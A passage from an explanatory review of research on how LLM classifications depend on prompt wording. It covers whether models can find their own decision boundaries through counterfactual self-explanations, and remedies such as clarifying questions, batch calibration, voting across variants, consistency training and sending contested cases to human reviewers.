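With no limit on the change, the models almost always crossed the boundary but went far past it. On the income task, a 13% overshoot is equivalent to about 20 years of age with education unchanged. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1,500,000, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the grid, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That revision is valid, but the owner of a small house would learn almost nothing from it about what separates the two labels.

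When the models had to make the smallest change, most revisions did not cross the boundary. The small overshoot is partly a selection effect, because it is measured only on revisions that crossed, and a small change crosses mainly when the case was already near the boundary. The models found a closest possible revision only 15% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

### Would a missing boundary excuse the failures?

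The prompt for the smallest change asks for a revision that falls "just the other side of your internal decision boundary". This target is definite if the model has a single boundary. It is also definite if the model has one boundary for each wording, because the original template is still in the conversation and shows which wording applies. If the model has only a graded tendency, the request needs a cut-off probability. With a cut-off of 50%, a revised case with a 51% chance of the other label has crossed the line, but in almost half of repeated runs the model won't give that label.

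If the model has no decision boundary for the task, the stored predictions would still contain a nearest case with the other label. But that case would be nearest only because of the particular prompt used, and self-knowledge wouldn't help the model find it. The failures would then be poor evidence that a model doesn't know its own boundary.

Mayne and colleagues reject this explanation because most of Llama's failed revisions on the income task also failed under all 50 rewordings. They also considered whether the models couldn't calculate distances. Given a house and four alternatives, o3 always identified the closest one, and DeepSeek-R1 70B did so 99.8% of the time, but neither reliably found valid minimal changes.

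Mayne and colleagues favour the explanation that models don't try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B on the house-price task, the model often referred to the decision boundary of some external model and never explicitly considered how it would itself label the revised house. Telling it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues also point out that standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation.

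The researchers reject the excuse convincingly for Llama on the income task, but their evidence for the other tasks is indirect. Unrestricted revisions worked at least 96% of the time on average, which would be very unlikely if the labels were scattered at random, so the models must have large regions with a consistent label. But a minimal revision has to land just past the edge of a region, and the edges could still be ragged. The researchers already have each model's prediction for every house and patient, so they could count isolated labels near the edges to see whether ragged edges explain some of the failures.

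### What users assume about the boundary

Even a valid counterfactual can mislead. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank's algorithm rejects her loan application, and the explanation is that it would have approved her with a balance of $14,000. She plans to save for two years and apply again.

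Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that turning 34 won't change the result. Both assumptions can fail if the boundary is irregular, even though the explanation is correct for the exact case described. Günther and colleagues propose that providers add a card stating how far each feature can change before the explanation stops being valid. If the bank used a prompted language model, the card would also need to identify the prompt template.

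### Later work on self-explanations

In September 2026 another group reported more encouraging results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on judging whether a film review was positive and how one sentence relates logically to another. Each model edited the text as little as possible to flip its own prediction. Each doubling in model size raised the share of successful flips by about 12 percentage points.

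Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later study, since the smallest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, and much of the later study's improvement could come from smaller models. The tasks also differ. Replacing "terrible" with "great" will flip most judgements of a short review, whether or not the model can locate its own decision boundary.

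The later study also defines minimality differently, as how much of the original text the edit preserves. It doesn't search for the smallest edit that would have worked, so it can't show whether a model changed more than it needed to. But one of its results resembles the earlier trade-off. When the models first had to identify the key evidence in the text, their edits became smaller and matched human judgements of the evidence better, but flipped the prediction less often.

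Other researchers ask models how they would respond to a change. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that current models have some skill at this but make systematic mistakes on simple questions. Training improved the skill, but the improvement did not consistently come from privileged access to the model's own decision process. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also trained models to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour, and the training carried over to a setting with hints planted in the prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets the model submit the altered case to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer, so it doesn't need to predict its own response.

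Self-explanations can still help people predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's answers more accurately after reading its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations improved predictions by both people and model judges. In one of their examples, the original question is whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the altered question is about a sports car.

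These findings are compatible with the failures on minimal changes. An explanation that mentions speed helps someone predict the answer about the sports car, but it doesn't give the exact speed at which the answer would change. Self-explanations seem to be better evidence of which features matter than of where the boundary lies. A single test of an explanation isn't conclusive, because both the answer and the explanation can vary between identical runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

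### Which claim the evidence supports

The table lists the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports. It applies when the variants are versions of the same question and a second readout has confirmed the labels.

| Observed pattern | Warranted claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One template and one run per case | The labels changed at these places in this run | Whether they would do so again |
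| One template, with the same labels in repeated runs | The model has a repeatable boundary under this template | Where the boundary lies under other wordings |
| Every case gets the same label | There is no boundary among the cases tested | Whether the model ignores the facts of the case |
| Wordings disagree only in a narrow region, and no more than repeated runs do | The model behaves as if it had one boundary with noise | Whether one internal signal produces it |
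| Each wording gives repeatable labels and the same order of cases, but the line moves | The model has one boundary per wording | Whether the wordings set different standards |
| Each wording gives repeatable labels but a different order of cases | The wordings elicit different criteria | Which criterion the user wants |
| The chance of a label changes gently and equally under all wordings | The model has a graded tendency, and a probability describes it better than a line | Whether stated probabilities match the sampled ones |
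| Labels far from any line change between runs and wordings | There is no usable boundary for this task with these wordings | Whether other features or formats would reveal one |
| One boundary with noise, plus an internal direction that predicts and controls labels under unseen wordings | The model has an internal boundary for this task | Whether it has one for other tasks |

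## Making predictions depend less on wording

When a stability test finds many contested cases, several methods can reduce their number. Rewriting an ambiguous question adds no computation per prediction, and calibration adds almost none. Voting across prompt variants multiplies the number of model calls, and retraining requires access to the model's weights.

### Clarifying the question

The simplest way to fix an ambiguous question is to define its terms. For example, the income prompt could define income as everything a person received in the past year before tax, including pensions and investment returns. A wealthy retiree would then count as having a high income even in a variant whose opening mentions "earnings".

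*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts, which contained no instruction, with ten that stated the task and the permitted labels. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the instructions raised average accuracy from 43.6% to 57.0% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6. But the instructions didn't always help. On film reviews, the standard deviation for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 5.1 to 11.9 points, and on news topics the instructions lowered accuracy.

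Probes trained on the models' hidden states worked almost equally well with both kinds of prompt, and the problems arose mainly in the final layers. The models apparently represented the task even without instructions but didn't turn it into a label. Some of the improvement therefore comes from getting the models to output a readable label rather than from making the underlying classification more consistent.

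Clarifying a question can also change its meaning. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a program that makes vague requests more specific, for example by changing "fix the code" to "debug the implementation based on syntax standards". It reduced the variation in quality scores for code by 40.7%. But the user's program may run and still give the wrong result, which syntax standards don't cover. The person who needs the answer should choose the clarification, and the new prompt needs its own stability test.

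The best wording differs from case to case, so using only the wording that performs best overall won't give every case its best wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared the gap between the best and worst templates for individual cases with the gap for whole datasets. On average, the gap for whole datasets was 54% smaller, because different templates were best for different cases.

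### Calibration

Batch calibration corrects for a wording that favours one label. With two labels, it takes the log-odds of "above" for each case and subtracts the average over a batch of cases. If a new wording adds 0.8 to every case's log-odds, the average also rises by 0.8, and subtracting it removes the shift. The method can't remove differences in how much the wording shifts each case.

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested batch calibration and other remedies on 52 tasks and eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They varied capital letters, separators, spacing and option numbering, but not the words. Compared with ordinary prompts containing two solved examples, batch calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across formats for six. The spread can miss changes in individual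 predictions, because answers that become wrong can be offset by others that become right.

Batch calibration works badly when one label is much more common than the other. In a batch of surgeons in their fifties, nearly everyone should be "above", but calibration would label about half of them "below" because their log-odds are lower than the batch average. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one class 90% of the cases, batch calibration's average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2. The method also needs label probabilities.

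### Voting and averaging

A vote gives each case the label that the model predicts for most variants. Averaging takes the mean probability of each label across the variants and chooses the label with the highest mean. Suppose the model's probability of "yes" is 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 on three variants. The vote is "yes" because two of the three probabilities are above 0.5, but averaging gives "no" because the mean is 0.40.

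If the model misread the variant that gave 0.10, voting is better than averaging because it limits that variant's effect on the result. If that variant drew on something the model is sure of while the others produced near-guesses, averaging is better. Voting also assumes that each variant contributes its more probable answer. If each reply is instead a single random sample, at least two of the three will be "yes" only 35% of the time.

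Seleznyov and colleagues found that averaging significantly reduced the spread for four of their eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format sometimes pulled down the average. They then tested voting with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten tasks. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek, with almost no change in accuracy. They attribute this result to voting's resistance to outliers, which is plausible, but they didn't test voting and averaging on the same models.

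Voting helps most when one answer is clearly more common. If each variant independently gives the usual answer 80% of the time, two variants agree in 68% of cases, and two separate five-variant votes agree in 89%. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports a similar rise for GPT-4o mini, from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9 with five and 0.95 with ten. But if only 52% of wordings lead to the answer "above", two five-variant votes still agree only about half the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a vote among an odd number of models is stable if most of them are individually stable and give the same answer. That condition is least likely to hold near the boundary.

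Voting across wordings also creates a new classifier. In the earlier house-price example, a vote among the five variants has a single boundary at 4,500 square feet, but the model's own boundary is still different under three of them. A consistent vote is therefore not evidence that the model itself has a single boundary.

Voting across rewordings also doesn't make the answers right. If the model gives the same wrong label for every rewording, the vote gives that label too. If the model independently has a 40% chance of being right on each rewording of a hard case, a majority vote over five rewordings is right only 32% of the time.

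### Asking more variants only when necessary

In Prompt Lottery, Subasic and colleagues compared ways of combining ratings from five judge prompts on three datasets with human ratings. The average rating correlated with the human ratings at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the most common rating. The correlation was 0.55 to 0.63 when they kept only cases where more than half of the prompts agreed, but this leaves out the contested cases. When they used the average rating for those cases, the correlation was lower on two of the three datasets than when they used the average for every case.

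To save calls, a small language model, DeBERTa, predicts from the prompt and the case whether the first answer will match the majority of all five variants. If it predicts a match, the system keeps the first answer. Otherwise, the system queries more variants. DeBERTa's training labels came from about 370,000 earlier judgements.

| Strategy | Reported calls per case | Majority decisions recovered |
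|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 44% |
| Several prompts for rating tasks, one for yes/no tasks | about 4.5 | 74% |
| Gate | about 2 | 86% |
| Five prompts every time | 5 | 100% |

Subasic and colleagues describe the gate's result as 86% of full robustness. One prompt already recovers 44% of the decisions, so the gate provides 42 of the 56 percentage points that full voting adds, or 75%.

The reported number of model calls is probably too low as well. The gate correctly skips the extra prompts for 69% of stable cases, but the calculation applies that rate to all cases. On rating tasks, only 44% of first answers match a majority. The gate wrongly skips 15% of unstable cases, so it would skip 0.44 × 0.69 + 0.56 × 0.15 = 39% of cases. With one call for each skipped case and the researchers' estimate of 4.25 for each remaining case, the average is about three calls. The researchers didn't test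 whether running one prompt three times would work as well.

A simpler rule for two labels needs no training. It runs three of the five variants first, and runs the other two only if those three disagree. This always gives the same label as a vote of all five, because two votes can't overturn three, but some cases that would have split 4 to 1 or 3 to 2 will look unanimous.

### Training for invariance

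Fine-tuning can make a model itself less sensitive to wording. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the correct answer more probable under one template per dataset, and multi-template training does this under several. Consistency training also penalises differences between the model's outputs under different templates:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × average Jensen–Shannon divergence between templates.

Cross-entropy is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, and λ sets how much the divergence matters.

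Sadrieh compared such methods on four models, using human-written templates and 48 training datasets with about 417,000 examples. The 11 test datasets used new templates and covered kinds of tasks that were not in the training data.

Training on several templates at once can pull the same parameter in opposite directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, this happened for 57% of parameters. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, removes the smallest 20% of each template's proposed changes. For each parameter, it then finds the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. If three templates propose changes of +3, +1 and −2, the ordinary average is +0.67, but Prompt-TIES uses +2.

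Each cell below gives the average score out of 100, followed by the variance across templates.

| Model | One template | Several templates, shuffled | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.1; 0.149 | 52.2; 0.114 | 50.0; 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.1; 0.133 | 54.8; 0.124 | 54.1; 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8; 0.036 | 65.8; 0.031 | 64.3; 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5; 0.033 | 59.9; 0.033 | 55.0; 0.034 |

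The score measures how much the generated answer overlaps with the correct one. The variance includes only cases that the model gets right under at least one template, because a model that is always wrong would otherwise look perfectly stable.

Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance on the two small models compared with shuffled templates, but scored 2.2 and 0.7 points lower. On Qwen3 8B, it scored 4.9 points lower and did not improve stability. Sadrieh trained the larger models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, and suggests that the merging method is unsuited to LoRA.

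The gain on the small models nearly disappears when the readout compares label likelihoods. The variance falls only from 0.165 to 0.151 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 for Qwen3 0.6B. Sadrieh argues that likelihoods can hide sensitivity to wording, because the readout supplies the possible answers. But Llama's variance started high with this readout, so it could have fallen much further. The training may have stabilised what the model writes more than which label it favours.

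The consistency penalty worked mainly on familiar wordings. For Llama 3.2 1B, the divergence between templates was 0.024 on the training tasks but 0.088 on new ones, which was higher than the 0.070 for one of the models trained on a single template. A companion paper, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), recommends trying simple multi-template training first. It reports that the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of average performance, whatever the method.

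However, some of those prompts require different answer words. In Sadrieh's results for Llama 3.2 1B with shuffled templates, the gap is 31 points across all test templates but only 13 across those with the same expected answers. Some of that drop comes simply from comparing fewer templates.

Seleznyov and colleagues had even less success with training. Fine-tuning on varied formats greatly improved accuracy, but it significantly reduced the spread for only one of eight models. Adding a consistency penalty lowered accuracy and widened the spread. Neither group trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of what the developers of leading models could achieve.

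Consistency training can also do harm if the templates aren't equivalent. Sadrieh applied the penalty only to templates with the same expected answer for every example in a dataset. That check would accept "income" and "earnings" as equivalent if the dataset contained no wealthy retirees. Training would then push the model to answer both questions the same way, and the model could lose a distinction that matters for retirees. Even with equivalent templates, the model may become consistently wrong. In one of Sadrieh's examples, Prompt-TIES gives the same wrong answer under every template.

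### Sending contested cases to a person

An organisation can also let the model decide only the cases on which the variants agree. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes voting rules that return "no consensus" when too few votes match. A stricter threshold usually makes the accepted answers more reliable but leaves more cases undecided. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases and five variants:

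| Votes | Cases | Correct majority labels | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 900 | 873 | 27 |
| 4 to 1 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 3 to 2 | 40 | 22 | 18 |

Accepting the majority label in every case gives an accuracy of 94%. Accepting only unanimous labels raises it to 97% and leaves 100 cases for people to decide. This doesn't catch the 27 errors in the first row, because the labels there are unanimous.

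A reasonable default is to send a case to a person if any variant produces a different label, a refusal or an unreadable answer. The reviewer should see the clarified question and the facts before seeing the model's labels. People should also check a random sample of the unanimous cases for shared errors. If there are too many contested cases to review, the organisation can accept 4-to-1 votes, provided they are accurate enough on a sample with known answers. If reviewers often disagree with one another, the question probably needs further clarification.

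### What to report

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of performance across plausible formats instead of a single figure. A range is still too little to show which cases flipped or why. A report of a stability test should contain:

- the full text of every variant, including any that the researchers dropped and their reasons
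- who or what wrote the variants, who checked that they ask the same question, and any cases that might deserve different answers
- the readout, its error rate under each variant, and the number of refusals and unreadable replies
- the number of runs per variant, with repeat agreement alongside cross-wording agreement
- a data file with the full output and label for every case, variant and run, plus the correct answer if known
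- a list of the contested cases, how common such cases are among those the system will actually handle, and the rule for sending them to a person
- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, and all settings, including the amount of reasoning and any agent harness
- for a combined prediction, the voting or averaging rule and the results for each variant on its own
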